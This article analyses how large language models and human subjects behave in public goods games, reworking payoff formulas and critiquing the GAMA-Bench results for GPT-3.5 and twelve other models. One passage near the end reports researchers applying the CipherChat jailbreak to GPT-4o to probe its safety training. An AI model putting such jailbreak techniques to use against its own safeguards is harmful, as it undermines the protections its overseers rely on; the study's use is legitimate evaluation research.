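# Cooperation and free-riding by large language models in public goods games, and the effect of the payoff parameters

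## The game, its returns and what people do in it

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which each player privately decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of what each put in. A player can therefore contribute nothing and still profit from what the others gave, which economists call free-riding. The same problem arises outside the laboratory with clean air, public health and national defence, which also benefit people who contributed nothing to them.

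Economists and psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1970s, and Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993) surveyed roughly the first two decades of results. Since 2023, researchers have also run the game with large language models. They describe the rules in a prompt, ask the model how many tokens it will contribute, report the outcome and ask again. Some models give nearly everything and some give nothing, and researchers have not agreed on why. A contribution of 10 tokens is hard to interpret without knowing how much the giver lost by contributing, how much the group gained, and what people do when the payoffs are the same.

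### The payoff formula

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of the game on language models and wrote down the payoff in its standard form. With R for the multiplication factor, player i earns in one round

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (R/N) × C

Here e is the endowment, the number of tokens each player receives at the start of the round; cᵢ is player i's contribution, from 0 to e; C is the sum of all contributions, including player i's; N is the number of players; and R is the number by which the experimenter multiplies the pot. The player keeps e − cᵢ, and the rest of the payoff is the player's share of the multiplied pot.

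The fraction R/N is called the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. It is the amount a contributor gets back from each token they give. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), however, use the name for R itself in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. An "MPCR of 2" in one paper and an "MPCR of 0.2" in another can therefore describe the same ten-player game.

In a game with R = 2, ten players start with 20 tokens each. If all ten contribute everything, the experimenter doubles the pot from 200 tokens to 400 and each player ends with 40. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If nine contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot doubles from 180 to 360 and each player receives 36, so the nine contributors end with 36 each and the free-rider with 20 + 36 = 56. If one player contributes 20 and the others contribute nothing, the pot doubles to 40 and each player receives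 4, so the contributor ends with 4 and the other nine with 24 each.

A player who gives everything instead of keeping it ends up with 16 fewer tokens, whether the others give everything (40 instead of 56) or nothing (4 instead of 20). The difference is also 16 for any mixture in between, because the formula adds up contributions without any interaction between them. For a player who wants only tokens, keeping everything is therefore best whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Everyone keeping everything is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

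In this example, each token contributed becomes two tokens in the pot. The contributor gets back 0.2 of a token, and the other nine players share 1.8. The private return is the contributor's own gain or loss per token, R/N − 1, which is −80% here. The group return is the gain or loss of all ten players together, R − 1, which is +100%. Saying that this game has "a negative return" may wrongly suggest that contributed tokens are lost, when they are doubled and mostly go to the other players.

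### From R below 1 to R above N

With N fixed at 10, players face quite different problems depending on R. The table compares a selfish player, who values only their own tokens, with a group-minded player, who values everyone's tokens equally.

| R (N = 10) | Private return | Group return | Selfish player | Group-minded player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −95% | −50% | keeps all | keeps all |
| 1 | −90% | 0% | keeps all | indifferent |
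| 2 | −80% | +100% | keeps all | gives all |
| 10 | 0% | +900% | indifferent | gives all |
| 15 | +50% | +1,400% | gives all | gives all |

When R is below 1, the pot shrinks. With R = 0.5, a player who gives 20 tokens gets 1 back, the other nine get 1 each, and 10 tokens are lost. Neither kind of player would contribute, so contributions in this range suggest another cause, such as a misreading of the rules or a habit of giving regardless of the payoffs. At R = 1, contributing only moves tokens from one player to the others.

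When R is between 1 and N, the game is a social dilemma, because the group does best if everyone contributes but each member does best by contributing nothing. Nearly all experiments use this range, and it is the only one in which the two players in the table make opposite choices. Most people presumably fall between those two players and value another person's token at some fraction of their own. The smallest fraction at which contributing becomes worthwhile is the break-even weight, which depends on N and R.

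When R is greater than N, a contributor gets back more than one token for each token given, so even a selfish player should contribute. But Hauert and McAvoy stress that a free-rider always ends a round ahead of the contributors in the same group, at any R. Suppose R = 15 and one player gives 20 tokens while the others give nothing. The contributor's payoff rises from 20 to 30, and everyone else's rises to 50. Hauert and McAvoy describe withholding when R is above N as an act of spite, because the player gives up tokens to make the others lose more. A player who does this has either misunderstood the payoffs or cares more about coming first than about earning a lot. A selfish player's best choice changes only at R = N, so it is useful to test values of R on both sides of that point.

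All of this assumes that R stays constant however many people contribute. That is rarely true outside the laboratory, and Hauert and McAvoy show that free-riding is not necessarily dominant when R varies with the number of contributors. Ledyard makes a similar point about games in which the pot pays out only if contributions reach a threshold. Players then face a coordination game, where giving can be worthwhile because one person's contribution can determine whether the group reaches the threshold. Results from threshold games therefore don't carry over to the plain game.

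### When the players know which round is the last

Most experiments repeat the game, often for ten rounds. Players receive a new endowment each round and are told the total contributions after it. In theory, if everyone knows which round is last, selfish players still have no reason to contribute, even to encourage others to contribute in later rounds.

In a ten-round game, backward induction predicts that selfish players will keep everything in every round. In round 10, there is no later round in which anyone could repay a contribution, so a selfish player keeps everything, as in a single game. All players can foresee this, so nothing a player does in round 9 will change what the others do in round 10, and keeping everything is best in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and so on down to round 1, and it would also apply to a game of a hundred rounds. Isaac, Walker and Williams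 (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, state that complete free-riding in every round is the only Nash equilibrium of their ten-round game.

This reasoning requires more than selfishness, however. Each player must follow it through, trust the others to do so, and trust that they have the same trust in everyone else. A selfish player who suspects that some others will keep matching contributions until late in the game can have good reason to contribute early. Isaac and colleagues list such doubt about other players' rationality, and failure to reason backwards, among the possible causes of the contributions they saw.

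The induction starts from a known last round, so it cannot start when the end is uncertain. Suppose the game with ten players, 20 tokens each and R = 2 continues after each round with probability δ, and all players follow the same rule: give everything as long as everyone has done so, and give nothing ever after if anyone has not. A player who breaks the rule earns 56 instead of 40 in that round, a gain of 16, but 20 instead of 40 in each later round, a loss of 20. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so a player gains nothing by breaking the rule if 20 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 16, which requires δ to be at least 4/9, or about 0.44. The general threshold is (N − R)/(R(N − 1)), the same fraction as the break-even weight.

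So a selfish player can rationally contribute at a private return of −80% if the odds of another round are slightly less than even and the other players follow the rule. That they will follow it is a big assumption. Everyone free-riding forever is still an equilibrium, and in a group of ten, one player's slip ends the cooperation for good. Ledyard tabulates two early experiments whose participants did not know the number of rounds. Contributions fell from 50% of the endowment to 9% in one and from 68% to 8% in the other. These results show that an unknown end is not enough by itself to sustain contributions. But the experiments are a poor test of its effect at higher MPCRs, because theirs were low for much or all of the range (from 0.34 down to 0.06 in the first and from 0.02 to 0.07 in the second).

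### What people contribute

For a single round Ledyard describes a typical case: four students with $5 each and a pot that the experimenter doubles, for an MPCR of 0.5. Theory for selfish players puts the total at $0 and the group does best at $20. The usual result is between $8 and $12, or 40% to 60% of the maximum, with some students giving nothing, some giving everything and some in between. (A person who had not followed the instructions might also settle on a number near the middle, a possibility that later experimenters took seriously.)

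The clearest early evidence on the payoff parameters is a 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, which Ledyard reports in detail. Participants knew there would be ten rounds. Across all conditions, they contributed 51% of their endowment in the first round and 37% in the last. (A summary table elsewhere in the survey gives 19% for the last round, which doesn't match the round-by-round figures.) Contributions fell from 43% to 17% at an MPCR of 0.30, but only from 60% to 57% at 0.75. Almost all of the decline therefore came from the groups with the lower MPCR, although human contributions generally fall over time in this literature.

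The experiment combined two group sizes with two values of the MPCR. Because R is N times the MPCR, the four combinations also separate the private return from the group return as far as possible.

| N | MPCR | R | Private return | Group return | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | −70% | +20% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | −70% | +200% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | −25% | +200% | 57% |
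| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | −25% | +650% | 59% |

The private cost of giving matters a good deal. In the two middle rows, which share a group return of +200%, people gave 57% when they lost 25% of each token they contributed and 33% when they lost 70%. The group return seems to matter too, but only when the private cost is high. Raising it from +20% to +200% at the higher cost increased contributions from 19% to 33%, while raising it from +200% to +650% at the lower cost changed them by only two points. A purely selfish player who understood the game would give 0% in every row. The worked example above, with ten players and R = 2, has an MPCR of 0.20, which is lower than any in the table, so any human figure for it taken from the table would be an extrapolation.

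The data are also noisy. Among experienced participants in groups of ten, first-round contributions were 46% at the low MPCR and 44% at the high one, which Ledyard suspects reflects randomness in opening moves more than any effect of returns. Contributions in single rounds ranged from 0% to 83%.

Larger groups might cooperate less simply because each member often gets a smaller share of the return. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested this by comparing groups of four and ten. The larger groups cooperated less when the MPCR fell as the group grew. With the MPCR held constant, group size had no significant effect, and any difference favoured the groups of ten.

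Six years later, Isaac and colleagues tested groups of up to 100 in 87 new experiments with 1,908 participants. In most of these, students earned up to three points on their course grade instead of cash and had days rather than minutes for each decision. At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no visible difference. Surprisingly, the large groups gave about the same at 0.30 as at 0.75, though the MPCR did affect giving in groups of 40 when the experimenters cut it to 0.03. Three groups of 40 that played for cash at 0.30 gave even more than the groups that played for grades, so the course credit probably didn't produce the result.

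In the last round of these experiments, 37% to 39% of the members of the 100-person groups contributed nothing, while 15% to 20% contributed everything. But the software entered a zero for any student who failed to log on, and these defaults made up roughly 35% to 45% of decisions in the groups' later rounds, so many of the apparent free-riders may have stopped taking part.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups in a regression and found that contributions rose significantly with the MPCR. They also rose when players could communicate, when groups kept the same players throughout, and when the instructions framed the game positively. They fell when players had unequal endowments or earlier experience of the game, and when experimenters asked players beforehand what they expected of the others. Ledyard mentions an analysis by Sally of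 130 treatments from 37 studies in which higher marginal payoffs went with lower contributions, but objects that it left out some relevant experiments and variables. Given Zelmer's later result and the controlled comparisons, the positive effect still looks reliable for small groups.

Ledyard sketches three theories that could explain why contributions rise with the MPCR. In each, people get something besides money out of the game: satisfaction from joining a group effort that succeeds, concern for everyone's earnings, or a dislike of unequal earnings. Since all three predict the rise, it isn't evidence for one over the others, but changing the group size can in principle help distinguish them. With the MPCR fixed, a token given in a larger group benefits more people at the same cost to the giver, so concern for others should increase contributions as the group grows. On Ledyard's algebra,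 a dislike of inequality should reduce them. The increase with group size at an MPCR of 0.30 fits concern for others better, and the flat result at 0.75 fits neither very well.

A single figure for human contributions would be a poor benchmark for a language model. Ledyard counts at least twelve design choices behind even his simple four-student experiment, including group size, whether the players see one another, whether contributions are public and how the experimenter pays out the money. For each choice, at least one researcher has found a significant effect on contributions. Across designs, one can expect little more than an opening contribution near half the endowment and a decline whose speed depends on the returns.

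### Giving more when others give more

People also respond to one another. In *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, a survey of the work that followed Ledyard's, Chaudhuri describes many participants as conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Unlike someone with unconditional concern for the group, a conditional cooperator among free-riders will end up free-riding too.

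It also suggests an explanation for the decline of contributions over the rounds, which Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) call a lingering puzzle in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. In a made-up group of ten players, suppose three never give anything and seven give 90% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it drops to 6.3 in the next round, then to about 4, then to 2.5. The seven follow the same rule throughout, and no one becomes more selfish or learns anything about the payoffs. If all ten followed that rule, the average would fall much more slowly, to 9 tokens, then 8.1, then about 7.3. Contributions would also decline if players slowly discovered that keeping everything pays best, so one cannot tell from the decline alone which of the two happened.

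## Ten copies of GPT-3.5 playing at a private return of −80%

In the widely cited paper *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of GPT-3.5 play a public goods game in which a player got back only a fifth of each token it contributed. The copies still contributed about 60% of their tokens, and their contributions rose from round to round, whereas contributions in groups of people usually fall.

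The game is one of eight in GAMA-Bench, a set of tests the researchers built to compare how well language models make decisions in groups. The others include an auction, a number-guessing game and a shoot-out. For most of their experiments, the researchers used GPT-3.5 (0125), OpenAI's January 2024 version of the model. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so its results are mainly of historical interest. But the paper contains two opposite interpretations of these results, and the same disagreement comes up with newer models.

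### The game and the prompt

The default game is the worked example from the previous section, with ten players, 20 tokens each and R = 2. Huang and colleagues had the agents play it for 20 rounds and repeated the whole game five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. All ten agents ran on the same model and started from the same prompt, so any differences between them in the first round came from chance. In later rounds, each agent also had its own record of past choices.

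GPT-4 wrote the prompts from descriptions of the games in research papers and on Wikipedia, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each agent first reads the number of players and rounds, then four rules that describe the standard public goods game. After each round, it sees every player's contribution and current token balance, the size of the pot, and its own gain. Agents can therefore identify any free-rider, unlike participants in many human experiments, who learn only the total contribution.

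Before every decision, the prompt also states the agent's goal: to "maximize your total token count by the end of the game."

This instruction from Huang and colleagues gave the agents a selfish goal. Experimenters who study people usually pay them but leave the goal up to them, so a person who contributes may simply care about what the others get. An agent that works out the payoffs correctly and pursues the selfish goal keeps everything, unless it gives now to draw larger contributions from the others later. Any other contribution goes against both the instruction and the Nash equilibrium. An agent that contributes nothing may just be following the prompt, without any selfish leanings of its own.

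Hope that others would contribute later is a weak explanation for the agents' contributions. The agents knew the number of rounds, so the backward induction described earlier applies. Even an agent that doubted the others' rationality would have no reason to give in round 20, the last round. Huang and colleagues list the known end as a limitation of their study because agents might cooperate at first and betray the group in the last round, but they report a rise in contributions and no such drop.

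### Fresh tokens or a growing fortune

It is unclear whether players start each round with 20 new tokens or with the tokens they have accumulated. According to the paper, each player has 20 tokens to contribute in each round, which suggests a fresh endowment. But the four rules in the prompt include no such endowment. The prompt gives the agent's current token count, carried forward from the end of the previous round, and the agent must choose a whole number between zero and that count. Taken literally, this describes a game in which tokens carry over and an agent can contribute everything it has accumulated. The user instructions in CUHK-ARISE's *GAMA-Bench* (2023), the project's code repository, don't resolve this.

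Cooperation is worth far more when players can contribute the tokens they have accumulated. If ten agents each receive 20 new tokens per round and can contribute only those, they finish with 800 tokens each if they always give everything and 400 each if they always keep everything. If each agent instead starts with 20 tokens, is given no more, and can contribute whatever it has, ten agents that always give everything double their holdings twenty times and finish with almost 21 million each, while ten that always keep everything finish with the 20 they started with. Backward induction leads a selfish player to keep everything in both games, but a player who expects the others to cooperate for a while has much more to gain from going along with them in the second.

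The scoring suggests that each agent received a new endowment of 20 tokens every round. Huang and colleagues divide the average contribution by 20 to get a share, which only makes sense if no agent can give more than 20 tokens in a round. If tokens had carried over, agents this generous would soon have given more than 20, and their scores would have turned negative. The percentages below therefore assume 20 tokens per round. But the agents may have seen their running totals in the prompt and believed they could contribute from them, which would be a different game from the one the researchers intended.

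### From scores to contributions

GAMA-Bench scores each game from 0 to 100. In the public goods game, the score is the percentage of tokens that the agents kept:

score = 100 × (20 − average contribution) / 20

A group that gives everything scores 0 and a group that gives nothing scores 100. (For R above N, where a selfish player should contribute, the formula instead rewards giving, but the published tests never go that high.)

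The run that Huang and colleagues show in detail scored 41.2, so the agents contributed 58.8% of their tokens, or about 11.8 tokens each per round. The other four runs scored 25.4, 45.7, 38.0 and 44.0. The average score across all five runs is 38.9, so the agents contributed 61% of their tokens on average.

In the displayed run, the average agent earned about 31.8 tokens per round, compared with the 20 that selfish players would have earned by contributing nothing. But each agent could have earned about 9.4 more tokens per round by keeping everything while the others played as before. Over 20 rounds, an agent with the goal of collecting tokens therefore gave up about 188 of them.

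GPT-3.5's contributions were also high by human standards. In the 1984 experiment described in the previous section, people in groups of ten contributed 33% of their tokens when they lost 70% of each token contributed. GPT-3.5 contributed nearly twice that share at a loss of 80%. The comparison is loose because the people played for money and had no assigned goal, but GPT-3.5's assigned goal should have made it contribute less.

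These scores depend on the version of the paper. In the first version, from March 2024, Huang and colleagues treated full contribution as the best strategy, because they expected a good model to put the group's welfare above its own. Under that scoring, the displayed run got 58.8 instead of 41.2. According to CUHK-ARISE, the scoring was reversed on 25 April 2024 to favour rational, self-interested strategies. The paper appeared with the new scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, under the title *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*.

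The researchers needed no new experiments for this because they changed only what they counted as good play. The later scoring fits the prompt better, because the earlier scoring gave a low mark to an agent that followed its instructions and collected as many tokens as it could.

### Nothing one round, everything the next

In the displayed run, the agents switched between free-riding and contributing all their tokens, so an average of 11.8 tokens is a poor description of a typical choice. If all 200 choices (ten agents, 20 rounds) had been either 0 or 20, the agents would have given everything about 59% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Agents that steadily gave 12 tokens would have received almost the same score.

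Huang and colleagues also found that total contributions clearly increased over the rounds. This is surprising because agents that learned from the feedback would have contributed less and less. The feedback listed everyone's contributions and token counts, so after every round in which some agents gave everything and others gave nothing, each agent could see that the free-riders had earned more. In a round with average contributions, for example, the experimenter doubles a pot of about 118 tokens and each player receives 23.5. The agents that gave everything end the round with 23.5 tokens, and the agents that gave nothing end it with 43.5.

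Huang and colleagues conclude from all eight games that GPT-3.5 mostly reacted to the outcome of the previous round and didn't work out the best strategy. That fits the alternation, although several rules could produce it. They also write that the model learns from earlier rounds and improves over time. In the public goods game, contributions rose over time, which counted as improvement under the March 2024 scoring but counts as a decline under the current scoring, so the claim no longer fits this game.

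### How much chance alone can do

Huang and colleagues then varied the temperature, the wording of the prompt, the role assigned to the agents, and R. Interpreting the results requires knowing how much the score varies when the settings stay the same. The five default runs give a rough idea, with scores from 25.4 to 45.7 and a standard deviation of 8.1. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a sixth run under the same conditions would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 14 and 63. The interval is this wide partly because there are only five runs.

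The paper gives a single score for each changed setting, and the default score next to it is the score of the displayed run. Each of these scores therefore seems to come from one run.

| Setting | Score | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Default (temperature 1, first wording) | 41.2 | 58.8% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 36.5 | 63.5% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 18.0 | 82.0% |
| Temperature 0.4 | 17.8 | 82.2% |
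| Temperature 0.2 | 10.7 | 89.3% |
| Temperature 0 | 15.3 | 84.7% |
| Second wording | 26.6 | 73.4% |
| Third wording | 45.2 | 54.8% |
| Fourth wording | 50.2 | 49.8% |
| Fifth wording | 24.2 | 75.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 56.1 | 43.9% |
| "Cooperative" role | 32.4 | 67.6% |
| "Selfish" role | 37.4 | 62.6% |
| "Mathematician" role | 25.6 | 74.4% |

Temperature has the clearest effect. At each of the four lowest settings, the agents contributed between 82% and 89%, more than in any of the five default runs, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores vary more with temperature in the public goods game than in any of the other games, although Huang and colleagues describe temperature as unimportant in most of the eight games and single out the guessing game as the exception.

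The agents contributed the most when sampling was least random. This rules out one simple explanation of the contributions, that GPT-3.5's most likely answer was to keep its tokens and random sampling caused it to give some away. A high contribution was apparently the most likely answer, and more randomness lowered contributions. This is roughly the effect one would expect, since an agent that picked numbers from 0 to 20 completely at random would contribute 50% on average.

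At low temperature, a model's answers have almost no randomness, so ten copies with the same prompt will tend to give the same answer in the first round. They then receive nearly identical feedback and probably give similar answers again. Such a run may amount to one sequence of decisions copied ten times, so its score is weaker evidence of the model's usual behaviour than 200 independent choices would be.

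### Wordings, roles and reasoning aloud

To test different wordings, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the default prompt four times and manually checked that the rules and numbers were unchanged. Scores ranged from 24.2 to 50.2. They conclude that wording can matter a lot and name this game as one of three examples. The evidence for this game is weak, because scores varied only slightly more across the five wordings than across five runs with the same wording. The rewriting also introduced errors despite the manual check. One rewritten prompt for the guessing game refers to the players' "median" in a place where the original refers to their average. If similar errors got into the public goods prompts, some of the differences in scores would reflect changed rules rather than changed phrasing.

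The researchers assigned roles by opening the prompt with a sentence telling the model it was a cooperative and collaborative assistant, a selfish and greedy assistant, or a mathematician. The "selfish and greedy" agents contributed 62.6%, slightly more than in the displayed run and almost exactly the average of the five default runs, so the role seems to have had no effect. A model that understood the payoffs should free-ride more when told both to maximise its own tokens and to be greedy. The "mathematicians" gave 74.4%, so a role that should favour calculation did not bring the agents closer to the calculated optimum. They gave more than the "cooperative" agents, though both figures are within or very close to the range of the default runs.

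Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, produced the highest score in the table, 56.1, and contributions fell to 43.9%. This result is outside the range of the five default runs but within the wide interval expected from chance, so on its own it is suggestive at best. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that step-by-step reasoning inadvertently made the model more self-serving and harmed the group. In the later version, they wrote instead that it helped the model recognise free-riding as the best strategy.

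With step-by-step reasoning, the agents still gave away more than two fifths of their tokens. The same prompt had a much larger effect in the Diner's Dilemma, another GAMA-Bench game, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. There, the share of selfish choices rose from 4% to 82.5%. The difference is more likely due to the harder calculation in the public goods game than to a firm preference for the common good, which would probably have limited selfish choices in the Diner's Dilemma too. In the public goods game, an agent has to divide R by N and compare the result with 1, while a diner only has to notice that others will pay most of the extra cost.

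### Nine agents and a constant free-rider

In another test, the researchers replaced one of the ten agents with a fixed player that contributed nothing in any round. (CUHK-ARISE's software allows any player to be a script that repeats a number, alternates between numbers, or relays a human's choices.) The other nine agents didn't know that this player followed a script, but they could see its zero in each round's results.

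Conditional cooperators would respond to a free-rider by giving less. Huang and colleagues report that the nine agents instead increased their contributions. The researchers had not expected this, and they interpret it as making up for the missing tokens. They show the result as a plot and give no numbers in the text. Contributions also rose over the rounds in the ordinary game, so the agents may have ignored the free-rider and followed the same upward path as before. In either case, they didn't punish it or copy it, even though it must have been among the highest earners in every round.

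### Contributions at five values of R

The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 might have learned the answers to the standard versions of these games from its training data. To check, they changed the games' parameters. In the public goods game, they tried R = 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 in addition to the default of 2.

| R (N = 10) | Private return | Group return | Score | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
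| 0 | −100% | −100% | 42.0 | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | −95% | −50% | 29.0 | 71.0% |
| 1 | −90% | 0% | 52.5 | 47.5% |
| 2 | −80% | +100% | 41.3 | 58.7% |
| 4 | −60% | +300% | 25.9 | 74.1% |

At R = 0, the experimenter multiplies the pot by zero, so every contributed token disappears and neither a selfish nor a generous player has any reason to contribute. The ten agents still contributed 58% of their tokens, practically the same share as at R = 2, where the experimenter doubles the pot. In an average round, they lost 116 of their 200 tokens.

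Contributions were highest at R = 4, as one would expect if the model responded to returns, but second-highest at R = 0.5, where half of every contributed token is lost, and lowest at R = 1. All five scores lie within the interval for repeated runs at the default setting. Noise could therefore be masking a weak response to R, and detecting one would take many more runs per value. A strong response can be ruled out with more confidence, because it would require contributions near zero when the pot pays nothing.

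The test also leaves out the most informative values of R, those above N = 10. All five tested values are below 10, so an agent that wants only tokens should always contribute nothing. At R = 15, it should contribute everything. If GPT-3.5 had contributed 60% there too, readers could not have attributed its contributions to generosity or the 40% it kept to calculated free-riding.

### Two readings in one paper

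Huang and colleagues conclude from the displayed run at R = 2 that the model is cooperative, "prioritizing collective benefits over individual self-interest." A few pages later, they note that contributions stay similar across different values of R, even at a zero return, and interpret this as "a lack of understanding of the game rules."

It is hard to accept both that GPT-3.5 put the group's benefit first and that it didn't understand what R does to the pot. If it didn't know whether its tokens would double or vanish, the benefit to the group can't have been its reason for contributing. The two readings could both be true if GPT-3.5 understood the default game and misread only the unusual ones, since descriptions of the game hardly ever include a multiplier of zero. But then it would be a strange coincidence that it contributed 58.7% in the default game and 58.0% in the games it misread.

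The researchers base their first conclusion on one value of R, at which generosity and confusion predict much the same behaviour. Their second conclusion is better supported for this model because it rests on a comparison in which generosity and confusion predict different behaviour, though it still relies on only one run at R = 0. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may have failed to adjust its play to the results of earlier rounds, which is also hard to reconcile with their claim that it learns from experience.

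"Cooperative" may also describe a superficial tendency to contribute when asked, without concern for the group or any weighing of gains. The model could have picked this up from ordinary writing, where "contribute" and "public good," both used in the prompt, mostly appear in approving contexts. Such a tendency would fit the agents' behavior, which was the same at R = 2, where contributing looks cooperative, as at R = 0, where it looks senseless.

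### The other twelve models at R = 2

The first version of the paper covered five models. Huang and colleagues later added eight more, for a total of thirteen from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model played the default game five times in a group of ten copies of itself.

| Model | Score (standard deviation) | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 (0.0) | 0% |
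| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 97.0 (0.8) | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 (3.0) | 9.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 90.6 (3.6) | 9.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.2 (1.8) | 10.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.7 (3.5) | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81.3 (5.9) | 18.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 68.5 (7.6) | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 43.5 (12.6) | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 38.9 (8.1) | 61.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.6 (11.7) | 72.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 19.6 (1.0) | 80.4% |
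| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 17.7 (1.7) | 82.3% |

GPT-3.5 is unusual in how much it contributes. Eight of the thirteen models contributed less than a third of their tokens, and seven of those less than a fifth. The other five were the three versions of GPT-3.5 and the smallest models from Meta and Mistral. Within a family, larger models contributed much less. Contributions fell from 80% to 9% to 3% as the size of LLaMA 3.1 increased, and from 72% to 16% between the smaller and larger Mixtral models. Google's newer Gemini model contributed nothing, compared with 31.5% for the older one. These differences are many times larger than the variation between runs, unlike most of the differences in the experiments on GPT-3.5 alone.

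The pattern could arise because more capable models are better at working out that each token returns only 0.2, or at following the instruction to collect tokens. But any agent that always answers zero gets a perfect score, even if it understands nothing about the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing in all five runs, and a script that always prints zero would have scored the same. To tell whether a model calculated its answer, one has to see what it contributes when the returns change.

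Having a model play against copies of itself can also exaggerate differences between models. If a model gives slightly less whenever the others give less, contributions among ten copies can keep falling over 20 rounds, and a small difference between models in the first round can become a large difference in the average. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't mix different models in one game, although their software permits it.

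Huang and colleagues changed their explanation of GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour when the scoring changed. In March 2024, its 10.8% contribution gave it the worst score of five models, and they attributed this to a preference for individual gain over collective benefit. After the scoring was reversed, the same behaviour earned it 89.2, and they attribute the good result to an aversion to the risk of investing. Neither trait is necessary to explain the behaviour. A contributor is certain to lose 80% of each token whatever the others do, so even an agent that doesn't mind risk has reason to keep its tokens. The agent doesn't have to be selfish by inclination either, because the prompt told it to maximise its own total.

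GPT-4o's stated reasoning does sound cautious, since it said it would lose nothing by contributing nothing. To test whether safety training was affecting its play, Huang and colleagues used CipherChat, a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety training), and expected that the model might become more selfish. Its score instead fell slightly, from 90.9 to 88.6, which means that contributions rose from about 9% to 11%. Huang and colleagues describe the jailbroken model as contributing less, but under their formula a lower score means a higher contribution. The two-point change is no larger than the variation between runs, so there is no sign that safety training made GPT-4o more or less generous in this game.

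## Concern for others or misunderstanding as explanations of the contributions

A language model that gives away tokens at a loss may value what the other players receive, or it may not have worked out that it is losing tokens. Huang and colleagues offered both explanations for GPT-3.5. Both predict giving at R = 2, but their predictions differ at other values of R, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out what concern for others predicts.

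### The break-even weight

Concern for others explains the contributions if the model understands how a contribution affects everyone's tokens, values a token for another player at some fraction w of a token for itself, and acts on that valuation even when the prompt tells it to collect as many tokens as it can.

How large w has to be depends on the game. Writing m for the MPCR, a player who contributes one token gets m back, so the token costs 1 − m. Each of the other N − 1 players receives m, and the contributor values those gains at w × m × (N − 1). Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

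w > (1 − m) / (m(N − 1))

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. With ten players and R = 2, a player who contributes a token loses 0.8, and the other nine gain 1.8 in total, so the break-even weight is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. A player who cares about each of the others half as much as about itself therefore has reason to give everything. At R = 1, the loss and the gain are both 0.9, so the break-even weight is 1. At R = 0.5 it is 2.11, so a contributor would have to value other players' tokens at more than twice its own. At R = 0 the others receive nothing, so no weight is large enough to give a player reason to contribute.

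The same formula gives the return at which a player switches from keeping to giving, R = N/(1 + w(N − 1)). In a ten-player game, a player with w = 0.1 switches at a return of about 5.3, and one with w = 0.5 switches at about 1.8.

The 1984 experiment on people fits this fairly well. Its four combinations of group size and MPCR had break-even weights of 0.78, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.04, and people contributed 19%, 33%, 57% and 59%. Contributions rose each time the break-even weight fell, as one would expect if people differ in how much they care about others and a lower threshold lets more of them in. (Other theories predict much of the same rise, so it isn't proof.)

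A single player with a fixed w should give everything when R is above its switching point and nothing when R is below it. It should do so in every round, because the cost and benefit of a token don't depend on what the others contribute. GPT-3.5's alternation between 0 and 20 tokens doesn't fit this. Small random changes in a weight very close to 0.44 could produce the alternation at R = 2, but GPT-3.5 should then have given nearly everything at R = 4, where the break-even weight is only 0.17, and almost nothing at R = 1. It gave 74% at R = 4 and 47.5% at R = 1.

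### Early chat models in simpler games

The better evidence of concern for others comes from games in which miscalculation is less likely. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play six economic games and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on a classroom platform. Each model played every role 30 times in separate sessions. Both models are now several generations old, so the results describe early chatbots.

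In the dictator game, where one player divides money with another who has no say, GPT-4 proposed an equal split. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting. In the first of five rounds, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. The public goods game had four players, and each received half of the total contributions, so R was 2 and the break-even weight was one third. On average, both models contributed more than people did. Both always contributed something, while many people contributed nothing.

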